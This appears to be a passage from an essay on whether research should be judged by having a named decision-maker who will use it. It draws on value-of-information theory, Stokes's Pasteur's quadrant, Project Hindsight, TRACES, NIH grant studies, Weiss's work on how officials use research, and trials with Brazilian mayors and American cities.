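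A new option can also make research more valuable, for example if it is promising but nobody knows whether it works. Philips and colleagues found that the value of perfect information changed considerably when they added a fifth strategy, the drug clopidogrel, to their comparison.

A low value of information can therefore mean that the people deciding already know enough, or that they are choosing from a poor list of options. Skyrms makes explicit that Good's proof assumes the same choices before and after the experiment. A study that gives the agency an idea for a better rule breaks that assumption, as does most research that creates new options. Researchers can't use the formulas above to calculate the value of such an idea beforehand, because they would already need to have the idea to include it in the calculation.

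### When everyone learns the result

Good's theorem concerns a single decision-maker. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave everyone worse off when several people deal with one another.

Imagine two farmers beside a river that will flood one of their fields this year. Either field is equally likely to flood, and a dry field yields a harvest worth 100. If the farmers agree in advance to share the harvest, each is sure of 50. Now suppose that before they sign the agreement, a forecaster announces which field will flood. The farmer with the dry field then has no reason to share, and the other is left with nothing. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected harvest is 50 with or without the forecast, but the forecast replaces a certain 50 with an even chance of 100 or nothing. If they dislike risk, both would have paid to prevent the announcement.

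The forecast could still help if it came early enough for the farmers to dig a ditch, and that benefit might outweigh the loss of the agreement. But the argument that nobody can lose from free information fails here, because a farmer who ignores the forecast can't make his neighbour ignore it, and what the neighbour learns changes the farmer's options.

Hirshleifer also showed that information can be worth a great deal to the person who has it without benefiting society. A grain trader who hears about a failed harvest before anyone else can buy cheaply and make a fortune. His profit comes from the people who sold to him, and there is no more grain than before. A study written for that trader would pass the addressee test and have a high value of information, yet most of that value would be a transfer from the sellers to him.

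For research on structural risks, calculating the value of a study to one addressee may leave out the study's main effect. The value of information might be very high for the first navy to learn a method of tracking missile submarines, but that figure would not include the danger of early escalation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. Researchers would have to work out how both sides would respond before they could tell whether the study was worth doing and safe to publish.

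## Research inspired by use but aimed at understanding

The addressee test and the value of information both start from a decision that somebody has to make. A lot of valuable research started instead from a problem, such as a disease that nobody understood well enough to have any options for treating it. Whether the test would have stopped such work depends on how practical problems and fundamental research are connected. American scientists and officials have argued about that connection since 1945.

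### Bush's line from basic to applied research

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run America's wartime research, gave the president a plan for peacetime science, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (Bush 1945). He wrote that basic research is done "without thought of practical ends" but is "the pacemaker of technological progress". On this view, now called the linear model, discoveries pass from basic research to applied research, then to development and production. Bush also thought that if anyone mixed the two kinds of research, the applied work would drive out the pure. If he was right, it is harmful to ask a physicist which official will use her results, because doing so pushes her towards whatever officials already want to know.

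*Completing the Bush Model*, by the political scientist Donald Stokes, explains that scientists hoped the plan would keep the government's money coming after the war while ending most of its control over what they studied. Bush proposed a foundation whose board would choose its own director. That proposal failed, and by the time the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in 1950, other agencies had taken over nuclear, military and medical research. The linear model survived, and it suited an agency whose main job was now to pay for pure science.

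### Stokes' two questions

Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, argued that research can aim at both understanding and use, which are not opposite ends of a line. His main example was Louis Pasteur, who wanted to understand fermentation and disease at the most fundamental level and did so by studying practical problems such as spoiled wine, sick silkworms, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people.

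Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions: whether the research seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use inspire it. He didn't think the answers had to be yes or no, but he drew them that way for simplicity.

| | Not inspired by use | Inspired by use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
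| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr was looking for a model of the atom and had no immediate use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted electric light that he could sell, and he didn't let his staff spend time on the deeper meaning of what they found. One night he noticed an odd effect in a heated filament, wrote it down and carried on. Stokes cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's suggestion that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed up the effect.

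Stokes never named the fourth cell but insisted that it was not empty. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's example of the careful records of markings and numbers behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. People compile such records because they are curious about particular things, without a general theory or a use in view. Klahr would also put several kinds of education research in this cell, including work that pools existing studies of classroom practice. That placement seems doubtful, since a school choosing between two teaching methods could use such a study straight away.

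Klahr mainly objects that people treat Pasteur's cell as the best one. He cites the argument, from a paper on business schools, that academics who pursue only knowledge, or only use, probably shouldn't work in a professional school. Stokes described the cells without ranking them, but his readers made them a standard for which research to admit. In a second, less famous diagram, he showed basic and applied research developing separately, with use-inspired research often linking the two.

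### A problem without a chooser

Use-inspired research needs only a problem in the world. The addressee test also needs someone whose choice depends on the result.

*Rethinking the basic-applied dichotomy* (Wolfe, 2016) describes how a serious practical problem led to one of Wolfe's own studies. Wolfe, who studies visual attention, noticed that airport baggage screeners were searching for something that was almost never there. He then asked how a target's rarity affects people's ability to find it, and he and his colleagues found that people often miss rare targets. The study added to the understanding of vision, but Wolfe names nobody who was waiting to change a particular rule in response to the result.

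A later study could pass the test. Suppose an aviation authority is deciding whether to insert images of fake weapons into its scans so that screeners see targets more often. It could run a trial and adopt the images only if screeners then missed fewer real weapons. But without the earlier finding, the authority would have had little reason to consider the idea.

Some of Pasteur's own work would have passed the addressee test. In the 1860s he showed silkworm breeders how to examine moths under a microscope and discard the eggs of diseased ones. A study of whether this produced healthy silkworms had obvious addressees, because each breeder could keep the eggs or throw them away. His research on the nature of fermentation would not have passed, because the winemakers who wanted help with their problem had no specific choice for it to inform. Many chemists thought fermentation was purely chemical,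 so nobody could have drawn up a table with "microbes spoil the wine" as a result and "heat the wine" as the winemaker's response. Heating, like the benefits agency's third rule, could not be included in a calculation until someone had thought of it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* was also inspired by a practical danger, aims to explain how that danger would arise, and has no addressee. Proposed theories of how a whole civilisation could stay aligned with human interests are even further from informing anyone's decision. The comparison with Pasteur is a little generous to this work, though, because he could heat one bottle and leave another unheated to see which spoiled, while researchers can't run a second civilisation as a control.

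### What went into weapons and inventions

If most useful results come from research aimed at a use, a test that rejects other research will do little damage. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out what it had gained from its spending on science. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other military systems. They compared each system with its predecessor, identified the new science and technology in it, and traced each advance to the "events" that produced it. An event was a new idea together with the work that tested it.

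The teams documented 710 events, 61 per cent of which were aimed at a specific system requirement. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in 1967 that only two events, or 0.3 per cent, came from undirected science.

These figures seem to favour the addressee test, but some of the details don't. The most widely used scientific contributions included information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and the transistor. In each case most of the research was independent of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew exactly what problems design engineers faced. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that a specific application was not enough to predict whether anyone would use a result. It thought the most important factors might be whether the scientist knew who needed the knowledge and whether the engineers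 knew which scientist was working on it. This supports asking researchers to name a user, but gives less support to rejecting a study because the named user has no decision that depends on the result.

The engineers were also poor at predicting what they would need to know. In at least three cases, work on a system began after mistaken assurances that the necessary science and technology were already available. About 41 per cent of the events behind the Lance missile, and about 60 per cent of those behind Minuteman II, took place after development had begun. If researchers had asked the engineers in advance which findings would affect their designs, the engineers would have given an incomplete list.

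The project had other weaknesses. Each team had about three months, and none looked at work from before the end of the Second World War. The count gave the transistor the same weight as a minor improvement to a fuse. The 1969 report itself warns against drawing conclusions about the value of science as a whole.

The National Science Foundation, which had an interest in defending basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Researchers in Illinois traced the origins of magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules). They followed some of the histories back to the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the key events were "non-mission" research, in which scientists sought knowledge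 without special regard for its application. All five innovations originated in such research.

### The effect of the look-back period

Hindsight covered roughly 20 years before each system, while TRACES covered more than a century. The difference matters because basic research tends to come early. In the TRACES histories, 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented events, which aimed at a specific application.

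One can estimate what TRACES would have found with a shorter look-back period. Of every 100 events it recorded, about 70 were non-mission research, 20 were mission-oriented research, and 10 were development. The estimate below assumes that all the development took place in the last 20 years.

| Kind of work | Events in the full history | Events in the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mission research | 70 | 21 |
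| Mission-oriented research | 20 | 12 |
| Development | 10 | 10 |
| **Non-mission share** | **70 per cent** | **49 per cent** |

A 20-year limit would therefore have cut the share of non-mission research in TRACES from 70 per cent to about half, which is still far above the 0.3 per cent that Sherwin and Isenson reported.

The choice of cases probably explains some of the remaining difference. Hindsight compared each weapon with an older one that did much the same job, so it didn't count any science that both weapons used. TRACES looked at new products. It also had only five cases, and each team of researchers decided for itself which events to call non-mission.

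*Where Does Innovation Come From?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019) defends Hindsight's 20-year limit on the grounds that the number of events in Hindsight's histories fell as the teams looked further back. This is a reasonable point, but it can't rule out an earlier wave of basic research like the one in TRACES.

The two projects may describe different situations. People who improve an existing product and researchers who study an existing rule at a benefits agency can usually say who will use their work. This is much harder for someone whose work will eventually lead to a product or institution that doesn't exist yet.

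### Following research forwards

In 1976 the American medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to medicine. With the help of many consultants, they selected 529 key articles behind ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease. The research in 41 per cent of these articles had no clinical aim at the time. Comroe and Dripps relied heavily on expert judgement, and when Jonathan Grant and colleagues re-examined the study in 2003, they concluded that nobody could reliably repeat it. Grant's team used citations to trace advances in the care of newborn babies and classed no more than 21 per cent of the underlying research as basic.

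Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all start with successes. A funder can learn from them where useful inventions came from, but not how many similar projects produced nothing useful. Even if 70 per cent of the key events behind an invention were basic research, the chance that any one basic study will be useful could still be tiny.

Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided this problem in 2017 by starting with the research. They followed about 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30 per cent produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in how likely they were to produce such an article.

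This is the best evidence here against judging research by how close it is to an application. But the NIH exists to improve health, so even its basic grants go to researchers in fields where disease is an obvious concern. The study therefore can't compare a modern Bohr with a modern Pasteur. Patents are also only a rough sign of use, because many never lead to a product.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) looked for more distant connections between 32 million papers and 4.8 million American patents. Among papers that had received at least one citation, 80 per cent were connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four links long. A researcher whose paper was three links away from a patent could hardly have named the person who would use the work. However, a chain this long doesn't prove that the inventor needed the first paper, since authors also cite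 work out of courtesy or habit.

More recently, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matthew Clancy (2025) examined more directly what a funder loses by being strict. They asked which past grants the NIH would probably have turned down if its budget had been 40 per cent smaller. Just over half of the drugs in their sample, which US regulators had approved since 2000, had a patent that cited research from at least one such grant. Some of those drugs would surely have existed anyway. Even so, reviewers had rated these grants lowest among those the NIH funded, which suggests that experts find it hard to identify projects they can safely reject.

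### Objections to Stokes

Stokes classifies research by what inspires it, which is a poor guide to its results. Bohr had no use in mind, yet Stokes writes that Bohr's ideas "remade the world". A chemist who hopes to cure malaria may learn nothing useful about malaria. Two scientists could run the same experiment for different reasons and belong in different cells of the table.

A researcher's aim can also change during a project. The Roots of Progress essay *Pasteur's quadrant* argues that Pasteur moved back and forth between discovery and invention rather than pursuing both at once. His work on fermentation began as an attempt to improve wine, beer and vinegar, and led to a discovery about how microbes live. His first engineered vaccine came out of research on animal disease, after a botched experiment gave him a clue. If this account is right, a study's place in the table and its result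 on the addressee test both depend on when one asks. Pasteur had nothing to offer farmers before the botched experiment, but soon afterwards he had a vaccine they could use or refuse.

Claiming to be inspired by use is also easy. A mathematician who studies knots can mention that DNA gets tangled, and anyone working on structural AI risk can say they aim to keep people in control of their future. Both may be sincere, but such statements don't help a funder choose between projects. Klahr quotes one education researcher who placed her entire field in Pasteur's quadrant, which makes the label useless for comparing projects within that field. The addressee test is harder to satisfy with a sentence in a grant application, because the funder can call the person named and ask what she would do.

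### From medicine to social research

Hindsight left out the social sciences, and most of the later evidence concerns drugs and patents. Stokes thought his argument applied more widely. He gives the examples of John Maynard Keynes, who wanted to understand how economies work in order to relieve the misery of the Depression, and the founders of modern demography, but he doesn't count how often such work succeeds. In education, the psychologist Lauren Resnick used his table to argue that anyone who puts basic and applied research on a single line is "doomed to fail" in joining them (reported in Education Week, 2003). Her argument concerns how to organise research and doesn't address how much of it proves useful.

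Social research without an addressee may be more likely to go unused than medical research without one, partly because drug companies have a strong motive to search the scientific literature. If an obscure paper on an enzyme suggests a treatment, a firm can patent the drug and profit from it, so the paper may reach a user its authors never imagined. No company earns a comparable profit by finding a neglected paper on how to keep governments dependent on their citizens. A ministry might look for one, but ministries have less time and less to gain.

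Social findings can also go out of date, so one that nobody uses for 20 years may no longer be true. Yeast ferments sugar today much as it did for Pasteur, but officials who learn that researchers are counting how often they overrule a computer may start overruling it more.

Governments draw on a wide range of research. Yian Yin and colleagues (2022) linked tens of millions of scientific publications to government documents, news stories and patents. The three kinds of source drew on different fields, but all tended to cite papers that were also influential among scientists. This is some evidence that officials can find good work that nobody wrote for them. It doesn't show that the work changed a decision, because an official may cite a paper that only helped her understand a problem or that supports a decision she had already made.

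Keynes opened his *General Theory* in 1936 by saying that he was writing chiefly for his fellow economists. They had no authority over the national budget, so the book would have failed the addressee test. Yet the British Treasury used his approach in its 1941 budget. By then Keynes was working in the Treasury and the war had given the government an urgent reason to listen, advantages that most theorists lack.

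For research on AI, the delay may matter more than anything else. Hindsight found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. If AI replaces most human work within a decade, a theory that no one uses for 20 years will come too late to inform the important choices. A funder who expects the change to take 50 years has a much better reason to pay for such a theory.

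## How officials use research

An official can find a study useful without changing any decision because of it. People who study government usually distinguish four ways of using research. The addressee test looks for only one, instrumental use, in which a finding directly informs a specific decision. In conceptual use, a finding changes how people understand a problem, but no immediate decision follows. In symbolic use, people cite a finding to justify a position or to appear evidence-based, when the finding didn't shape the choice. In process use, people change how they think or work because they took part in the research, whatever it found.

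### One case of each

In the late 1970s Paul Hill ran a large evaluation that the US Congress had ordered, and it led to many specific changes in federal education law. Patton presents it as a model of instrumental use and quotes Laura Leviton, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, to explain its influence. Hill had worked on the congressional staff and knew which debates were no longer open to compromise. He looked for findings on questions the parties could still negotiate, which the addressee test calls live choices, and his team supplied the wording for the amendments.

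A manager of a federal health project told Patton's team about a conceptual use. After an evaluation, her colleagues redefined some of the groups they served and reconsidered how their services fitted together. She said they changed "how we thought about what we were doing" more than what they did, and she believed this had been beneficial over time.

Symbolic use is common when agencies ask for money. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), the sociologist Carol Weiss quotes a federal official who was preparing testimony: "The one time where I give a damn about references is Congressional."

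Process use is less familiar, though the William T. Grant Foundation's *What are different ways research can be used?* includes it among the uses that researchers and their partners should plan for. Patton once evaluated a leadership programme for a charitable foundation. The foundation liked his approach so much that it paid him to train other people in it and made the approach central to its own evaluation work. Patton lists this as an unintended use, but it is also a process use, because the foundation adopted his method rather than a finding about leadership.

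Real cases often fit more than one description. One administrator in Patton's study ended a pilot programme after a negative evaluation, which he said carried "about a third of the weight" in his decision. Whether this use was instrumental depends on his other reasons. If they were evenly balanced, a positive evaluation would have saved the programme. If they all pointed towards closure, the evaluation only made him more comfortable with a choice he would have made anyway.

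The same findings can also serve several purposes. D.A.R.E. is an American programme in which police officers teach schoolchildren about drugs. A school board might stop paying for it after learning that it has no effect on drug use, while a police chief might defend it by citing only the finding that pupils trust the police more afterwards. Some school administrators felt they had to drop D.A.R.E., despite local support, because it was not on the federal government's list of approved programmes. They encountered the evidence as a requirement, so the addressee in that case was whoever drew up the list.

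Persuasion is especially hard to classify. One of the officials Weiss interviewed read research to clarify his own thinking before he took a position, and later looked for articles that would support it. Anyone who saw only his footnotes would call this symbolic use. But the research may also have changed the votes of legislators who heard him, which would make their use of it instrumental, though they would have heard only about the studies that supported his position.

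### Weiss on enlightenment

In a 1977 article, "Research for Policy's Sake", Weiss argued that officials use research less "to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". She called this the enlightenment function of research. Carrie Conaway, a former head of research at the Massachusetts education department, reports using Weiss's article in this conceptual way. She writes that reading it sooner would have made her work much easier, because it broadened her idea of what impact looks like.

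Two years later Weiss set out seven things people might mean by "using research". AcaWiki's summary of that article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, describes them as follows.

| Meaning | How research enters policy |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | Basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application |
| Problem-solving | People agree on a goal, and research helps them choose the means |
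| Interactive | Researchers, politicians, journalists, planners and interest groups pool what they know |
| Political | People who have already taken a side use the findings in argument |
| Tactical | An agency gains from supporting research, whatever it finds |
| Enlightenment | Concepts and general ideas gradually shape how people see an issue |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow wider fashions of thought |

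The knowledge-driven meaning is Bush's linear model. Weiss thought it rarely described social science, because findings there are seldom authoritative enough to guarantee their use and are hard to turn into technologies.

The problem-solving meaning is closest to the addressee test. Weiss wrote that for a commissioned study to work this way, there must be a well-defined decision and people responsible for making it. The decision must depend at least partly on information, and someone must identify which information. The findings must fit the circumstances, be clear and well supported, reach the decision-makers while they are still wrestling with the issue, make sense to them, and not offend strong political interests. Weiss called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" and thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect it often.

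The addressee test turns much of Weiss's list into an entry requirement. This is a sensible way to find the few studies that could directly affect a decision, but Weiss observed that such studies usually affected low-level, narrow decisions. A funder who applied the test strictly might fund many studies of sign-off forms and none of whether an agency should automate its decisions at all.

Weiss did not think enlightenment was always good. False generalisations spread along with true ones, sensational work gets the most attention, and important work may go unnoticed. Social research also tends to complicate an issue rather than settle it, so supporters of almost any policy can find a general idea that suits them. She thought the word "enlightenment" had a "comforting quality" because it suggests that true ideas will prevail without any special effort.

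### What officials told interviewers

The evidence for these claims comes mostly from interviews. In 1973 and 1974, Nathan Caplan and his colleagues at the University of Michigan interviewed 204 senior officials in the executive branch of the US government. The officials described 575 times they had used social science, or just under three each. In a later review, the National Academies cite this work on the conceptual role of social science, which is to give officials a broad base of information for their decisions.

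Caplan's figure combines very different kinds of use, and the officials decided for themselves what to mention, so it doesn't mean that 575 decisions would have gone differently without the research. Caplan and his colleagues recognised that the question was difficult. In a passage that Weiss quotes, they wrote that asking an official for instances of use means asking him "to atomize his conception of social reality". An official remembers an idea because it has become part of his whole view of a problem, which also makes it hard for him to separate it out again.

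Patton's follow-up of 20 federal health evaluations was similarly encouraging. Of those who responded, 78 per cent of decision-makers and 90 per cent of evaluators said the evaluation had affected the programme. Most also reported wider effects, on legislation or on general thinking about the issues. Yet none of the evaluations led directly and immediately to a major, concrete decision. More often, an evaluation removed some of an administrator's doubts, confirmed what people close to the programme already suspected, or sped up a change that had begun.

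The high percentages are partly due to the breadth of the question. Patton's team asked about any impact on operations, planning, funding, policy, decisions or thinking, and let each person define impact. Someone who had spent months on an evaluation would probably think of at least one example. Patton acknowledged this, and described the typical effects as ripples rather than waves. His respondents mostly considered these effects worth having.

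Weiss and her colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies and asked whether they consciously used social science when making decisions.

| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| No, never | 11 per cent |
| Not consciously | 22 per cent |
| Yes, but without describing how | 10 per cent |
| Yes, with general uses | 50 per cent |
| Yes, with specific uses | 7 per cent |

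Seven per cent is about 11 people, and few of them could identify both a finding and the decision it had affected, even though the interviewers pressed them so hard that Weiss calls it nagging. One who came close directed a local clinic where only about 35 per cent of the patients who applied for treatment continued with it. He searched the literature for ways to improve their first visit and found several helpful papers. His use was instrumental, but he found the research after it was finished, and the researchers need not have known about him.

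When the interviewers asked for the title of a useful study, 72 per cent of the officials named one, though nearly half of those gave an incomplete reference. Some picked a title off the bookshelf. Many objected that the question made no sense, because they couldn't say what any one study had contributed.

These results fit other work from the same period. Knorr (1977) asked whether policymakers' use of social science knowledge was symbolic or instrumental. Weiss counts Knorr's study, along with Caplan's and Patton's, among several that found officials using research more widely than critics had claimed. But officials did not often apply one study's findings to a pending decision and follow its recommendations.

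A later survey reported more direct use. According to Patton, Shea followed up 332 Canadian programme evaluations in 1991 and found reports of instrumental use for 55 per cent and of conceptual use for 65 per cent. At least a fifth must therefore have had both, although evaluations with more of one kind of use generally had less of the other. The 55 per cent is probably so much higher than Weiss's 7 per cent because Shea asked about evaluations, each of which examines a particular programme that somebody runs, while Weiss asked about social science in general.

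### Truth tests and utility tests

Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas (1980) also tried to find out what makes a study seem useful. They gave the same 155 officials summaries of real studies and asked how likely they were to use each one. The officials seemed to apply two tests.

In the truth test, officials asked whether they could trust the findings, judging by the quality of the research and by whether the results fitted what they already believed. Quality mattered more when the results were unexpected. In the utility test, they asked whether a study suggested practical steps or challenged current practice. They could value a challenge even if the study didn't say what to do.

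The truth test is a useful addition to researchers' interview with an addressee. The head of the benefits agency may say that she would require sign-off if officials overruled 25 per cent of refusals. But if she expects the figure to be 2 per cent, she may not believe a finding of 25 per cent. The researchers should ask her what evidence would convince her.

The utility test poses more of a problem for the addressee test, which credits research that gives an official a practical option but not research that challenges her policies without giving her anything definite to do. But Weiss and Bucuvalas measured what officials said they would use, and an official risks nothing by telling an interviewer that she welcomes a challenge to her own policies.

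### Decisions that nobody makes

Many of the officials Weiss interviewed could not say how research affected their decisions because they did not think they made any. They ran divisions of federal institutes, state programmes and local hospitals. They said they advised, planned, drafted, argued and drew up budgets. In trial interviews, a question about their decisions caused so much discomfort that Weiss's team replaced it with one about the main functions of their jobs.

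Officials at each level of government told the interviewers that the real decisions were made elsewhere. Federal officials said that Congress decided and they wrote guidelines to match. State officials said they did the paperwork to pass the money on. Local officials saw only the rules that came with the money. Researchers looking for an addressee in this system could have asked officials at every level and been referred elsewhere each time.

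Weiss explains that policies often build up through small steps, a process she calls decision accretion. In one of her examples, a local programme with more applicants than places rings a federal agency to ask what to do, and a staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Over the next few weeks, programmes in three more cities ask the same question and get the same answer, and the advice soon becomes policy without anyone having compared the options. Policies can also arise as side effects, as when a town adopts strict environmental rules to protect its coastline and open spaces and thereby keeps out poorer families.

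This is a serious problem for a test that begins by identifying a choice. Before the first call, the staff member could not have told researchers which choice their study might change, because she did not know she would have to make one. She would still have drawn on whatever she had read about waiting lists when she picked up the phone.

The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. Officials get used to the software and read fewer files. A manager notices that reviews take less time and doesn't replace two people who leave. The training course drops its session on deciding claims by hand. By the time the head considers requiring sign-off, she may have too few people who could do it competently. Because small steps close off alternatives, as Weiss points out, there may be no real choice left by the time a decision is visible enough to have an addressee.

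Researchers can get around part of the problem by copying Weiss's change to her interview. They can ask an official what she would write differently in the guidelines, the budget or the training course, instead of what she will decide. A person who denies making decisions may still say that she would keep the training session on deciding claims by hand. She has the authority to make that choice, and a study could change it. This approach won't work for the unexpected phone call, or for policies that emerge when several offices act without knowing what the others are doing.

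### The case for counting conceptual use

If research mostly works by changing how people see problems, a test that counts only instrumental use overlooks much of what research does. The test would also favour questions that officials already know how to ask, although research may be most useful to them when they don't yet know which questions to ask.

Researchers can claim conceptual use for almost any study. Patton's example is an Inter-American Development Bank evaluation of efforts in six Latin American countries to hand public services over to local control. The bank distinguished real decentralisation from "deconcentration", in which a government tells citizens they have new powers but keeps control of the money. The distinction is valuable, and it would be worth applying to any system that is said to keep people in charge. But Patton describes only what the bank found and doesn't name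 anyone who thought differently afterwards, so his example shows only that the finding could have had conceptual use.

Most of the evidence that people do think differently is self-reported. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, criticise studies of research use for relying uncritically on surveys and self-reports. Kathryn Oliver and colleagues (2014) later reviewed 145 newer studies of what helps or hinders policymakers in using evidence. Few of the studies clearly defined "policy", "evidence" or "policymaker", and data on how policy was actually made were still scarce.

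Officials can both overstate and understate their use of research when they report it themselves. Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, a study of immigration policy, notes that many officials and politicians see themselves as using knowledge to solve problems. They may sincerely describe a use as instrumental when they only used the research to support a position they already held. Davies and Nutley point out that organisations also build findings into procedures, tools and benchmarks. A caseworker may follow a checklist without knowing that it came from a study, and would then tell an interviewer that she never uses research.

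Even a true report that research influenced an official doesn't show what one study contributed. An official who has absorbed an idea from 50 papers would probably have absorbed it from 49. This weakens any single study's claim to have made a difference, though it doesn't justify rejecting all 50. Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily a benefit either, since the new idea may be false.

Davies and Nutley also repeat Shove and Rip's warning that researchers and funders can end up "believing in users of their own making". This mistake is even easier to make when the imagined user is a reader whose thinking will broaden than when it is a minister with a decision to make.

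### Looking for a changed idea

Conceptual use does sometimes leave traces. In 1998 Vincent Felitti, Robert Anda and colleagues published a study linking abuse and other "adverse childhood experiences" to illness in adulthood. In 2009 several American states began using the study's category to ask about such experiences as a group in their official health surveys. The connection is unusually clear, partly because Anda worked at the federal agency that coordinates the surveys, which gave him a more direct route into an official questionnaire than most researchers have.

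A changed definition in official documents is better evidence than an official's memory, because anyone can compare the documents from before and after. Suppose the benefits agency's guidance says a refusal has had "human oversight" if an official had the chance to overrule it. Researchers then show that officials rarely open the files. If the next version of the guidance says an official must have read the file, the agency has changed its definition of oversight.

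The researchers would still need to show that their study contributed to the change. Before publication, they could record which definition they expect the agency to change and in which documents, so that they can't search every speech afterwards for a favourable phrase. Drafts and minutes might show when the new wording appeared and who proposed it. The researchers' claim would be much weaker if a court had criticised the agency in the same month, or if a similar agency that never saw the study made the same change.

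They should also check whether the new idea changes what officials do. If an agency puts "meaningful human control" in the title of its strategy but carries on as before, the use is symbolic. Changes in what officials count, which cases they send for review, or which options they give a minister are harder to dismiss as symbolic. They border on instrumental use, since somebody had to approve them.

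Collecting this evidence takes work, and it arrives long after the funder has paid for the study. Davies and Nutley doubt that impact assessments are a good way to judge whether research was worth its cost, because the effects are complex, unpredictable and slow. They prefer to use such assessments to learn how research spreads. A funder still has to choose between proposals. If a team promises to change how officials think, the funder can at least ask which document would show the change.

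## Whether designing for a named user works

The addressee test assumes that a study is more likely to change a choice if the researchers know beforehand whose choice it is. Patton supports this with Shea's survey of Canadian evaluations. Evaluators who had identified specific decision-makers to take responsibility for using the findings reported significantly more instrumental use. The more hours they had spent with the programme's staff, the more instrumental use they reported.

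The original study, Shea's (1991) doctoral thesis, is less encouraging. In 1988 Shea posted questionnaires to the members of two Canadian evaluation societies, 68 per cent of whom replied, and to the heads of 135 university departments, 21 per cent of whom did. His figures therefore come mostly from evaluators describing what became of their own work. He found only "partial support" for the idea that an evaluation's use depends on a key decision-maker who takes responsibility, and he couldn't replicate American researchers' findings on the causes of use.

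An evaluator who stays in touch with a programme's director is more likely to learn how she used the report than one who only posts it to her. Shea and Towson (1993), in *Extent of Evaluation Activity and Evaluation Utilization of CES Members*, report that 11.3 per cent of the society members who had recently completed an evaluation didn't know how anyone had used it. The remaining 275 supplied the data. Contact with a decision-maker can therefore increase the use that evaluators report without increasing use itself. Plans to use an evaluation may also lead to contact, because a director who already intends to act on it is easy to identify and willing to give her time.

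Shea's finding that instrumental and conceptual use were inversely related may not mean that researchers who design for one decision give up some broader influence. In his survey, 98 per cent of respondents reported at least one of three kinds of use, the third being persuasive use, which 40 per cent reported. If the three kinds had been independent, about 9 per cent of evaluations would have had none. When nearly everyone reports some use, those who don't report one kind must report another, which pushes the figures towards an inverse relation.

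Kothari (2002), in *The Contextual Approach in Health Research*, made a more direct comparison, examining whether Ontario public health units' use of a research report depended on their involvement in it. Kothari and her colleagues reported in a 2005 article that the involved units understood the report better and valued it more, but did not apply it more. The comparison covered only a few units and was not randomized.

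### Telling mayors what works

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. A local instructor explained what the letters should say, presented results from several trials and gave the mayors a short brief to take home. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came.

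Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited municipalities with the rest, then adjusted for the mayors who had stayed away. They estimated that attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 per cent. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between zero and about 20 points.

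This is good evidence that officials can act on research they didn't ask for. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy, partly because it was cheap and easy to adopt, but they already knew from focus groups that mayors wanted more tax revenue.

The experiment can't show that the mayors' choice depended on the evidence, because every mayor at the session heard the same favourable findings. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the findings might have worked as well. A proper test would need some mayors to hear that the letters had failed.

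### Cities that tested their own letters

A study of American cities comes closer to that check. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioral Insights Team, which helps governments apply psychology. Most of the trials tested a new or reworded letter or email, such as a simpler notice asking drivers to pay a traffic fine.

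The cities had almost everything the addressee test requires. In a working paper on the same trials, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) explain that each project began with a request from the city. City staff helped to choose the outcome and design the letter, and the team tried to test only letters that the city could plausibly adopt. The staff who worked on a trial usually decided afterwards whether to use its results. They received a short report and a presentation, and 14 of the 15 contacts asked to recall the result got it right.

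Even so, the cities went on to use a tested letter in only 27 per cent of cases, and the results made little difference.

| Result of the trial | Trials | Cities that adopted the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 16 | 25 per cent |
| Positive, but not statistically significant | 24 | 25 per cent |
| Positive and statistically significant | 33 | 30 per cent |

Researchers and practitioners who tried to predict these figures expected 47 per cent in the last row. The sample is small, so the cities may have responded to evidence somewhat more than the table suggests. The first two rows combined differ from the last row by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

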